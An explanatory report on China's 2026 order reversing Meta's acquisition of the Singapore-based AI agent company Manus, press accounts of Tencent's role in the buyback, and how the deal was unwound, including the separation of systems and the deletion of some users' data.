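# Tencent's 2026 talks to buy into Manus after Beijing ordered Meta to give it up

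## What is Manus, and why did Meta have to give it up?

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as research or building a website, with little supervision. The name also refers to the company that makes it. The company's parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought Manus at the end of December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Four months later, the Chinese government prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. According to press reports in July 2026, Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs WeChat, was leading talks to buy Manus from Meta. By August, a group of earlier investors had bought it back.

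### The product and its founders

Butterfly Effect released Manus in early March 2025 as an invitation-only preview. According to Fortune (2025), the company presented it as a general agent that could screen résumés, plan trips and analyse stocks from basic instructions, and a demonstration video set off a scramble for invitations. Some early users thought it rivalled anything on the market, while others found that it was slow, crashed before finishing and got facts wrong. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product".

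Manus runs on other companies' models, which makes it only loosely comparable to DeepSeek, the Chinese company commentators likened it to. DeepSeek trains its own models, and one of them, cheap and capable, had unsettled Silicon Valley that January. Soon after Manus launched, its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, confirmed that the agent used Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Ji (2025) later explained the choice in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. Ji's previous startup had trained its own models, which became irrelevant overnight when GPT-3 arrived. Building on the best available models let the Manus team ship improvements in hours instead of weeks, and the product could improve whenever those models did.

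The agent works in a loop. A user sets a task, and the model picks one action from a fixed list of tools, such as opening a web page or running a command. Manus carries out the action and adds the result to the record the model reads before picking the next action. Ji put the average task at about 50 tool calls. Over that many steps a model can drift from its goal, so the agent keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it works. This keeps the plan near the end of the text the model is reading.

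All of this happens on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. Manus said in a January 2026 post that each task gets its own machine, with a browser, a file system and the means to write and run code. One task cannot disturb another, and the work can continue around the clock without using the customer's computer. So the company could offer a buyer the software around the models, the engineers who had built and rebuilt it, and its paying users.

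The three publicly prominent founders of Manus are chief executive Xiao Hong, Ji, and Zhang Tao. Xiao started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology followed in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly developed the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

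Butterfly Effect's first investors were also Chinese. Chinese media reported that it had raised more than $10 million from investors including the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China). Tencent reportedly also invested early, well before the July talks, according to Associated Press' *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025).

### The move to Singapore

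In spring 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million round in Manus. Bloomberg reported at the time that the round valued the company at about $500 million, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. Manus has confirmed the $75 million but not the valuation. It wrote in a December 2025 update that Chetan Puttagunta, a Benchmark partner, had joined its board.

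American money in a Chinese AI company was politically awkward in Washington. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts American investment in certain Chinese AI systems. This regime is often called "reverse CFIUS", after the committee that screens foreign investment into the United States (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). In May the Republican senator John Cornyn publicly attacked Benchmark for subsidising America's biggest rival in AI (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*).

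Over the following months the founders took the company out of China. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), they did so to escape this American scrutiny and to prepare for a multibillion-dollar sale. UTS says that by mid-2025 a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company had replaced the Beijing-centred structure. The Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., had existed since about 2023, before the product was public, but control and people moved there in 2025. The founders also had a commercial reason to look abroad. Manus sold only outside China because its agent relied on American models, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025).

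Of its roughly 120 employees in China, Manus moved just over 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off the rest, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. Manus told the Chinese outlet The Paper only that it had adjusted certain teams to improve efficiency, as TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) reports. The company also closed its Wuhan and Beijing offices, deleted its Chinese social media account and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses, according to Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026). Only months earlier, state media and the Wuhan government had praised Manus as the next DeepSeek. By December it had 105 people, in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

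### Meta's purchase

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. It would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website, while Meta planned to build the agent into its own products. Neither company disclosed the price. People familiar with the deal put it above $2 billion and said the two sides reached agreement in about ten days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). Other press estimates reached $2.5 billion or more.

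Meta was searching worldwide for AI companies to buy and spent only a few weeks on due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before it commits. The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, neither Meta nor Manus asked for Chinese approval for the sale or the earlier move to Singapore.

Meta was mindful of American opinion, and a spokesperson promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the deal and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. Keeping that promise required Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG to give up whatever shares they held. The promise reassured Washington, but it also meant that a product built by Chinese engineers would come entirely under American ownership.

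### The investigation and the founders' travel limits

On 8 January 2026, He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, told a press briefing that the ministry would work with other departments to assess and investigate Meta's acquisition of Manus. He listed the rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Reuters carried the announcement the same day, in a dispatch by Cash and Xu. Some Reuters coverage says Beijing began looking into the deal in April 2026, but that was the month of the decision. Other outlets put the start soon after the purchase.

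No official statement gives a start date for the formal foreign investment security review that led to the April decision. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that several regulators had been examining the deal since January, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body that later announced the ban. An April start seems unlikely because Zhou gives the review's three stages as 15, 30 and 60 working days, and all of them would have had to be completed in under four weeks.

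If the press reports are right, the NDRC was involved by March. The Financial Times reported on 25 March that the commission had summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing that month, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave China. The newspaper cited three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The two men, who were based in Singapore, could still travel within China. Five sources later gave Reuters a similar account.

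Three news organisations with their own sources reported that officials told Xiao and Ji to remain in China during the review, but it is less clear how formal the restriction was. According to the Chambers analysis, The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance to stay rather than an exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter, and the Chinese authorities have never confirmed the limits.

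### The April order

The one-sentence decision came on 27 April 2026. According to the English version of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the NDRC announced that the office in charge of foreign investment security review had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The office did not name Meta or give reasons. When reporters asked the foreign ministry about the decision the next day, a spokesman referred them to the competent authorities.

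The office is part of the NDRC, which runs the review system with the commerce ministry under rules in force since January 2021. According to Zhou, a lawyer at JunHe in Beijing, a foreign investor must file before investing in defence-related sectors or taking control of a business in other sensitive fields, including important information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Control means more than half the shares, or any smaller holding or arrangement that gives the investor material influence over decisions, staff, finance or technology. The office can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits a deal that has already gone ahead, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Chinese law allows no appeal to a higher authority or a court.

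*China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, calls Meta's purchase the first completed deal that China has ordered undone under the 2021 rules. The firm also explains why Beijing used a security review instead of the tools the commerce ministry had mentioned in January. Export controls and data rules can stop a transfer of technology or information, but they don't let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Merger control does, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning, neither of which a security review required.

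### Why China claimed authority over a Singapore company

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The order does not explain why the deal was a matter for Beijing, so the reasoning has to come from state media and lawyers.

Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects the explanations that state media gave within days. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV quoted Shen Ziying, a lawyer who specialises in these reviews. Shen argued that a general-purpose agent is plainly important information technology, that Meta would gain actual control of it, and that the companies should have filed for review but did not. According to the commentary, reviewers may also look through a foreign holding company, and if the core technology, staff and data come from China, selling that company counts as foreign investment in China.

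The Chambers analysis reconstructs the legal reasoning. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly". The office referred to a "project" rather than to the Singapore company, which suggests that it treated the product, the team and the technology as a single thing that had started in Beijing and then moved abroad. On that reading, Meta's purchase of the Singapore company was an indirect investment in a Chinese project. The analysis acknowledges that this is only a plausible reconstruction and that the office never explained exactly how the law applied to the deal. Nobody outside the government can tell how much connection to China is enough to meet this test.

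Of the three links that state media named, the one to people is the strongest: Chinese engineers built the early product at a Beijing company, and two of the founders were in China when the order came. The link to technology is more debatable. Manus had no model of its own, though Zhou says its value lies in the system design and the methods for directing several models at once. China's list of restricted technologies offers limited support, because its entry on AI interfaces covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The link to data looks weakest, because Manus sold only abroad and had blocked Chinese users, and the office published nothing about what Chinese data the company held.

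Despite doubts about the legal theory, Meta had little room to resist because no appeal was available and two of the founders reportedly could not leave China. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By then, Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its own products. The Financial Times reported that Meta could find a new buyer or sell Manus back to its former investors, including Tencent.

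## What did the July 2026 reports say about Tencent and Manus?

On 18 June 2026, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that former investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were taking part in a plan to buy Manus back for the $2 billion Meta had paid, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*. On 10 July, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder. Reuters and Bloomberg followed with reports from their own sources. All of the sources were anonymous, and none of the companies confirmed the talks at the time. In August, a group including Tencent bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

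### The Financial Times report

The Austrian finance site finanzen.at linked to the article that morning and reproduced its headline, *Tencent leads deal to unwind Meta’s $2bn Manus acquisition* (2026). The line beneath it described Tencent as "set to become largest shareholder".

The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the discussions. *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026), published in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 about an hour later, gives the fullest account of what they said. Most of Manus's investors from before the Meta deal, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, were discussing a purchase together with the company's management. The purchase would reverse Meta's acquisition at the same $2 billion valuation. Tencent would probably buy the most shares but remain a minority shareholder. New investors might join, while some earlier ones, including Benchmark, probably would not. The parties were still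 negotiating and had not settled the details.

Tencent, Manus and ZhenFund did not reply to the newspaper's requests for comment. Meta and HSG declined to comment. *騰訊據報參與AI初創Manus「贖身」交易 勢成為最大股東*, 張's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, matches this account on the two sources, the minority stake and the companies' responses.

The Chinese account adds in brackets that Tencent would not have control. That may be the site's own explanation of "minority", since 張 mentions only the minority position. Holding a minority stake is not quite the same as lacking control, because a shareholder with less than half of a company can still have a great deal of power through board seats, vetoes or special voting rights.

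### Reuters and Bloomberg

Reuters published its own report within two hours. The Business Times ran it at 12:45 p.m. Singapore time as *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder* (2026). Some copies are datelined 9 July, but according to the text, the sources spoke on Friday, which was the 10th.

Reuters reporters Potkin and Wu credited the Financial Times with the story and cited three sources of their own. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder. One of them and a third person briefed on the matter said Tencent and Manus's original investors, including ZhenFund and HSG, were planning to buy the company from Meta for "no less than $2 billion". Tencent, Manus, Meta, ZhenFund and HSG did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

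A longer version of the Reuters report in The Standard adds background on the Meta deal but nothing further about the talks. Reuters did not report whether Tencent would hold a minority or majority stake, whether Benchmark would take part, or how Manus would operate afterwards.

Bloomberg published two reports, and only the second used its own sources. *Tencent in talks to become largest holder of Manus, FT reports* (Anderson, 2026) summarised the Financial Times article and its two sources. *Tencent in talks to acquire large stake in Manus*, the later Bloomberg report as published in Malaysia by The Star, cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter". They said Tencent was leading the talks and would become the "largest external shareholder", in a deal at "the same valuation of US$2bil". They named ZhenFund and HSG as other participants. Tencent and Meta did not respond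 to requests for comment.

The three reports agree that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG were among the buyers, that Tencent would become the largest or largest external shareholder, and that the price would be around $2 billion. Three news organisations with their own sources provide stronger evidence than one, but their source counts shouldn't be added together, because the Financial Times's two people may be among Reuters' three. All the sources may also have come from the same side of the negotiation. On 10 July, only the Financial Times's sources were cited as saying that Tencent would remain a minority shareholder and Manus would remain independent.

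### Largest shareholder, majority owner or buyer?

These descriptions of Tencent's position can differ a great deal in practice. The reports gave no figure for Tencent's stake, so the percentages here are only illustrative. If Tencent owned 30% of Manus and nobody else owned more than 25%, Tencent would be the largest shareholder, but the others could together outvote it if each share carried one vote. If Xiao, the chief executive, owned 35%, Tencent's 30% could still make it the largest external shareholder, but not the largest overall. A majority stake would mean more than 50%.

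Bloomberg's "external" is therefore more careful than "largest shareholder" alone, because it allows for a founder to own more than Tencent. It is unclear from the July reports whether a founder would, so "largest outside shareholder, with a minority stake" is the description the original reporting best supports.

The Decoder's *Tencent moves to buy majority stake in Manus* wrongly attributed the majority stake to the Financial Times, whose sources had described a minority one. The same confusion appears in wallstreet-online's German article *Meta muss zurückrudern*. Its summary says Tencent is negotiating for a majority, while the body, citing Reuters, says Tencent could become the largest shareholder. Li's (2026) report for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes, *Tencent seeks control of Manus*, likewise opens with talks about becoming the largest shareholder, a weaker claim than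 its headline makes.

Other headlines described Tencent as buying the whole company, including China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Tencent is reportedly in talks to acquire Manus from Meta*. This mistake is easier to understand, because a group was trying to acquire Manus and Tencent was its largest member. The text of both articles describes a joint purchase with earlier investors.

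Over the next three days, Chinese outlets reported further evidence that Tencent would take a minority stake. In *腾讯洽购Manus*, published on 11 July in the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, 林 (2026) wrote that a Chinese group led by Tencent reportedly planned to buy all of Manus's shares from Meta. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Tencent would remain a minority shareholder and would not take a controlling stake. Tencent had not responded by publication. "Remain" refers to Tencent's investments in two of Manus's funding rounds before Meta bought the company.

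On 13 July the Hong Kong financial news service etnet quoted another unnamed person, described as close to the deal, as saying that Tencent would be only an outside shareholder with a minority stake (*騰訊據報擬收購Manus，或維持少數股東地位*). 杨 (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, traces the remark to the Chinese outlet Caiwen.

The Financial Times and Bloomberg reported that Tencent was leading the deal, but Caiwen's source said regulators were directing the change of ownership, with private investors jointly replacing Meta's money so that Meta could leave. These accounts could both be true, since Beijing had ordered the sale and the investors still had to agree on who would buy and on what terms. But the claim that regulators directed the purchase itself, beyond ordering Meta out, rests on one anonymous source, who may have wanted to play down Tencent's ambitions.

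### The price

The reports also described the price differently. Reuters' sources said the group would pay Meta "no less than $2 billion". The Financial Times and Bloomberg reported a valuation of $2 billion for the whole company, which they said was the same as in Meta's purchase. A price of exactly $2 billion fits both descriptions, but only Reuters' wording allows for a higher one. Caixin's August report of $2 billion gives no sign that the buyers paid more.

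"The same valuation" was a rounded figure, since Meta had reportedly paid more than $2 billion. The Next Web's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* uses both figures, with "more than $2bn" for Meta's purchase and "the same $2bn valuation" for the buyback. The July reports therefore show that the parties were treating $2 billion as the reference price, but not that Meta would get back all the money it had spent.

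The $2 billion figure was a valuation of the whole company, not the price of Tencent's stake. At that valuation, a 30% stake would cost $600 million. Headlines that put Tencent, "acquire" and "$2 billion" together made its likely spending look much larger than the sources had suggested. Tom's Hardware added to the confusion by writing that Manus itself had to pay Meta back. The Financial Times, Reuters and Bloomberg all described investors buying the company, with management also involved in the discussions.

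### Where the independence claim came from

According to the headline in Tom's Hardware, Manus "expects to remain independent of Chinese tech giant", but the article quotes no one from Manus. The company had not replied to the Financial Times or immediately responded to Reuters. The claim appears to come from the people who spoke to the Financial Times, and Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Tencent Eyes Largest Individual Stake in Manus* credits it to that newspaper.

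Those people predicted that Manus would keep operating from Singapore and that Tencent would not absorb it into its own business. They said the investors were backing the deal because they believed Manus could stay independent and eventually list its shares in Hong Kong. The listing was much less certain than the Singapore base. Manus might first have to restructure to satisfy Chinese regulators, and the accounts of the report give no date for the listing.

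The independence the sources described mainly concerned where Manus would work and whether Tencent would merge it into another business. A large shareholder can still influence the strategy of a company that keeps its own office, name and management. The accounts do not mention board seats, voting rights or limits on what technology Tencent could use, which would be better evidence of who makes the decisions.

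Manus's sale to Meta also gave reason for caution about the July reports. Southern Metropolis Daily recalled in July that, at the time of that sale, ZhenFund partner Liu Yuan wrote that the company, its team and its product would all stay independent, while Manus integrated deeply with Meta's main consumer products. According to the Financial Times's sources, Meta then quickly built Manus into its platforms, including its advertising system, and had to separate the two again after the April order. The July version of the promise was weaker evidence of how Manus would operate than Liu's, because it came from unnamed people during negotiations rather than from a named investor in a completed deal.

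On 11 August, Manus announced on its website that it was leaving Meta and would again operate as an independent company, according to 杨.

### Tencent's shares on 10 July

Tencent's shares fell about 2% in Hong Kong on the day of the reports, while most other large technology companies rose. Xiaomi gained 3.36%, and Alibaba, JD.com and Kuaishou each gained more than 2%, according to 中金在线's *港股收评* (2026). The Hang Seng Index, the main measure of the Hong Kong market, rose 0.6%, but the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 0.21%, as 东方财富网's *7月10日港股收盘* (2026) also records.

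The market report does not explain why Tencent fell while its peers rose. The Manus news may have contributed, since it broke during the trading day. The Financial Times article was out shortly after 11 a.m. in Hong Kong, if the time stamp on the Austrian site is local time. But the market had other troubles that afternoon. The technology index had been up as much as 2.7% in the morning before it reversed. The market report attributes the reversal mainly to two AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, whose early shareholders became free to sell for the first time since the companies listed. Memory-chip shares also dropped sharply.

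The cost of the deal also seems too small to explain the size of the fall. Bloomberg called Tencent China's most valuable company, and 2% of its market value would be more than the price of all of Manus, while Tencent was expected to buy only a part. Investors could have disliked the deal for other reasons, such as the political attention it might bring, but a single day's closing prices are not enough to tell whether they did.

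## How was a completed acquisition reversed?

Meta sold Manus back to its founders and most of its former investors at a valuation of $2 billion. The April order had required "the parties involved to withdraw the acquisition transaction", in the translation used by CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Meta's purchase had closed about four months before the order, so the money and shares had already changed hands. Reversing it required a second sale, separating the two companies' staff and systems, and deleting some customers' data. Manus did not formally resume independent operations until 1 September.

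### The obstacles in April

The sellers already had their money when the order came. Benchmark, the American venture firm that had led the 2025 funding round, had passed its share on to the investors whose money it manages, as venture firms do after selling a holding, a person familiar with the matter told Julia Hornstein of The Information that week. To cancel the original sale, Meta would have had to recover money from investors it had never dealt with.

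Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, told Hornstein that he expected Meta to have difficulty getting its money back from Manus's investors. He called such a reversal "close to unprecedented and almost impossible".

Besides the money, Manus's integration into Meta made the deal difficult to reverse. Manus's staff and technology were by then part of Meta's operations, and its executives reportedly were too, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), an article from the Irish technology site Silicon Republic.

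Beijing nevertheless wanted the deal undone quickly. The American Bazaar (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the authorities gave Meta and Manus a preliminary deadline of several weeks to reverse the transaction and return Manus's Chinese assets to their original state. Regulators also considered penalties if the companies could not fully rescind the deal. It is unclear what restoring the Chinese assets would have involved, since Manus had closed its Beijing and Wuhan offices the year before. The timetable seems to have slipped, because Caixin's report of a completed buyback came about 15 weeks after the order.

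According to the same summary, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund planned to cooperate if Meta went ahead with the unwinding. Meta therefore had the advantage of potential buyers who knew Manus and had recently received cash for their shares in it.

### Who could buy

The first buyback plan to become public came from Manus's founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao. Bloomberg reported in May that they had begun discussing how to raise money for a purchase at a valuation of at least $2 billion. A month later it was unclear whether those discussions had advanced much, according to *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations data* (2026), the Nigerian outlet News Times' copy of a later Bloomberg report.

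By June, the earlier investors had their own plan for a $2 billion buyback, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. HSG and ZhenFund were considering using fresh capital to buy Meta's position, according to Reuters' summary. Both firms had already received their proceeds from the sale to Meta. If they had passed that money on to their own investors, as Benchmark had, they would have needed new funds to buy back in. Benchmark would not take part.

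The group included no outsiders because regulators had blocked an earlier attempt to bring new investors into the buyback, according to *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*, a September Bloomberg story in The Business Times. The story says regulators viewed the deal as a strict return to the original state. The blocked attempt was probably the founders' effort from May, although Bloomberg gives no date and does not name the investors.

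It is unclear when regulators ruled out new investors. The June plan already relied on earlier investors, which suggests that the decision had been made by then. But the Financial Times's sources still thought on 10 July that new investors might join, so either the refusal came later or those sources had not heard of it. The authorities published no such condition with the April order, and the only evidence for it is Bloomberg's reporting.

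Limiting the buyback to people who had owned Manus before Meta would fit the requirement in China's review rules to restore the earlier situation. A buyback open to anyone would also have removed Meta, but regulators would then have had to decide whether the new owners were acceptable, particularly if some were foreign.

The reversal could not fully restore the old ownership because Benchmark stayed out. Beijing could block a newcomer much more easily than it could make an American venture firm reinvest. None of the reports gives Benchmark's reasons. The firm had paid out its proceeds, so it would have had to find new money. It would also have faced American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and the criticism that its first investment had drawn in Washington. Reinvesting might have looked even worse than the first investment, since The Information reported in June that Manus was considering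 restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China.

Benchmark's absence mattered because it had been Manus's largest shareholder before the Meta deal, according to the person close to Manus who spoke to Caixin. For Meta to leave completely, someone had to buy Benchmark's former stake, and with newcomers excluded, only the founders and the returning investors could do so. Tencent bought it and so became the largest outside shareholder. Bloomberg gave the same explanation in September.

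### Where the money went

The buyers paid Meta, and the effect on each earlier investor depended on whether it bought back in. Suppose an earlier investor had owned 10% of Manus. It would have received $200 million when Meta bought the company at a $2 billion valuation, then paid Meta $200 million to buy back its 10% at the same valuation. Apart from taxes, fees and anything it earned on the cash in the meantime, it would have had the same stake and the same amount of money as before.

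Now suppose that Benchmark had also owned 10%. It received $200 million from Meta, passed the money to its own investors and did not take part in the buyback. Tencent paid Meta $200 million for those shares, so Meta recovered its money from Tencent instead of Benchmark. The result was much the same as if Tencent had bought Benchmark's stake directly at a $2 billion valuation, except that Meta held the shares for a few months in between.

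Bloomberg describes Benchmark's return as "multi-fold". The round Benchmark led in spring 2025 reportedly valued Manus at about $500 million, so a sale at $2 billion would have returned roughly four times its investment in less than a year.

Meta probably lost some money on the deal. It had reportedly paid more than $2 billion for Manus and had spent months absorbing the company before having to separate it. The costs of absorbing and separating Manus are not public.

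The evidence that the buyback went through is good, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. On 12 August, a person close to Manus told Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other main shareholders from before the Meta deal had bought the shares back for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Bloomberg's September story also treats the buyback as finished and gives the same valuation, but it includes the founders among the buyers, while Caixin's source did not mention the founders. Neither outlet reports when the shares changed hands. Manus has confirmed the separation from Meta in its own notices, without naming the buyers or the price.

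Benchmark kept its proceeds, as Aquila had expected, but he was too pessimistic about the deal. The parties arranged a new sale, so Meta did not need to recover anything from the people it had paid.

That solution depended on Manus still being worth about what Meta had paid. Manus had grown quickly, and its former owners wanted it back. Aquila might have been right if the business had shrunk under Meta's ownership. The earlier investors would then have had little reason to return at $2 billion, and Meta would have had to accept a large loss or ask the sellers for their money after all.

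### What Meta's accounts show

Meta has disclosed little about this. On the company's earnings call two days after the April order, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how important Manus was to Meta's plans for agents, and where the technology and the deal stood. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, replied that "we're still working through the details" (transcript of Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). She had no update and did not address Manus's importance.

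The accounts for that quarter are not much more help, because they run only to 31 March. A company that has decided to sell a business normally lists it among assets held for sale. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, describes only one group of such assets, data centres worth $1.48 billion.

The filing also shows that Meta spent $372 million in cash on businesses and intangible assets between January and March, far too little to include $2 billion for Manus. If it paid that sum in cash, most of the payment probably fell outside the quarter. Meta also recorded $2.17 billion in acquisitions that it had not yet paid for. That is close to the reported price of Manus, but the filing does not break down the amount and Meta was buying other companies and assets too, so the figure is not good evidence of when the sellers were paid.

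The buyback probably took place in the third quarter, from July to September. In its results for those months, published in October, Meta (2026) highlighted a $9.89 billion legal charge but no gain or loss on Manus. Meta could still have lost a few hundred million dollars on the resale, because with quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion it could have left a loss of that size out of the highlights.

### Separating the staff and systems

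Meta began separating the two businesses before the sale was complete. By June it had stopped sharing data with Manus and barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems.

Reports differ slightly on when the companies split their operations. Bloomberg's September story says the split was completed in May. TechDefused's *Meta severs Manus data access as $2 billion buyout is unwound* dates the loss of access to the start of the month it was published, apparently June. Reuters noted on 18 June that Bloomberg had reported the split the previous week. The two dates are compatible if the companies finished most of the work in late May and the block on access took effect on 1 June. Either way, the split came within about five weeks of the April order and at least a month before the reported completion of the buyback, so Meta still owned Manus but ran it separately for part of the summer.

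Separating the systems first made sense for both Beijing and a buyer. Beijing was reportedly concerned that China would lose valuable technology to a rival, and Meta could have learned more with each further week of shared systems. A buyer would want a company that could operate without its previous owner.

Customers could not see the split at first. Manus kept adding features after the April order, including data from Similarweb, which measures website traffic, and tools from Shopify, which makes software for online shops. In June, users could still connect the agent to Instagram and to Ads Manager, the service businesses use to advertise on Meta's platforms.

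Those connections are weak evidence that the companies remained entangled. In the week of the April order, Meta had begun testing a way for any advertiser to connect an advertising account to an AI agent, Li said on the earnings call. An independent Manus could offer a similar link, just as it offered one to Shopify. Meta's earlier use of Manus's technology inside its advertising system was a much closer tie.

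### Deleting customers' data

On 11 August, Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and would first have to delete data belonging to some of its users. It explained why in *A Note to Our Users* (2026). The deletion would cover data those users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day of Meta's acquisition. It would begin at 8 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August and continue through the 24th. Affected users could download a backup before the deletion began and upload it again from 25 August.

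Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" and said there had been no security breach. It did not name the jurisdictions or say how many of its "millions of users" lived in them. During the backup period it stopped selling new subscriptions "for affected regions only", so who was affected evidently depended partly on location. Manus gave the deadlines in American Eastern and Central European time as well as Singapore time, which may indicate where the affected users were, or just where Manus has many customers.

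China required the separation, but Manus did not say that China also required the deletion. The rules behind the deletion may well have been those of other countries, since Manus had blocked visitors from China and stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

Manus deleted users' work and two days later invited them to put it back, possibly because it could not carry over data it had collected under Meta's ownership. If users supplied the data again, the independent company would have received it directly from them. This is an inference from the cut-off date and the order of the steps, and Manus did not give this explanation.

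What an affected user stood to lose depended on when the account and any subscription began. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) divides individual accounts into three types:

| Account | What Manus kept | What Manus removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before 29 December 2025, with details unchanged since; no active paid plan, or one that began before that date | The account and any paid plan | Tasks created or updated since 29 December, and connections to other services |
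| Opened before 29 December 2025, with details unchanged since; active paid plan that began on or after that date | The account | The same tasks and connections, plus the paid plan, with a partial refund |
| Opened on or after 29 December 2025, or with an email address or other user details changed since then | Nothing | The whole account and all its data, with a partial refund of any active plan |

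The third type included some long-standing customers. Someone who joined in the summer of 2025 and changed their email address the following spring would lose everything, including work that predated Meta's purchase, unless they made a backup. Manus also deleted a whole team's accounts and data if the team owner's personal account was of this type, even if other members had joined earlier.

Manus let customers whose plans it cancelled keep using the service free until the deletion began, and it promised refunds within seven days. It also sent reminders through the app and by email, but people who had signed up with an Apple ID or a Facebook account got them only in the app because Manus had no email address for them.

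The deletion went ahead as planned. Affected users could not get into their accounts on 24 August, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026). Manus also closed email and chat support for the whole period, as it had warned in a separate help notice.

From 25 August, users could restore their data, but they had to do it themselves. Each could complete the process only once, so they could not add a missed file later. In a team, only the owner could restore the shared data. Websites that affected customers had built with Manus went offline on 23 August and stayed offline until their owners uploaded a backup, according to Manus' guide to restoring data. The reversal of Meta's purchase could therefore leave a small business that hosted its site on Manus without a website for at least two days.

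Manus set no deadline for restoring data, but it kept no copy of what it deleted, so users without a backup could not recover their work. The number of people affected is unknown.

On 1 September Manus announced that it had "formally resumed independent operations" and that the founding team would continue to lead it. It also reminded users with backups to restore them. Caixin Global's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported the restart the next day and also described the company as under its original founders.

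### What the sale could not reverse

The buyback returned the shares and the split stopped the flow of data, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned. They had access to Manus's people and technology for about five months, from the end of December until May or June.

This matters more for Manus than it would for a company with its own AI model. A buyer can return a model's files and delete its copies. But much of Manus's value lay in the system it had designed around other companies' models, and an engineer who has worked with such a system can remember the main ideas and build something similar. The reports of the split cover data sharing and access to systems, but not whether Meta had to delete code or accept limits on using what it had learned.

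The loss may have been limited. Ji had published some of the team's most useful methods in 2025, months before the sale, so Meta's engineers could have read about them without buying the company. Agents are also changing quickly, and techniques that compensate for a weakness in one generation of models may be unnecessary in the next. Manus's staff also learned from Meta, since they worked in its offices and had access to its internal data systems until the split.

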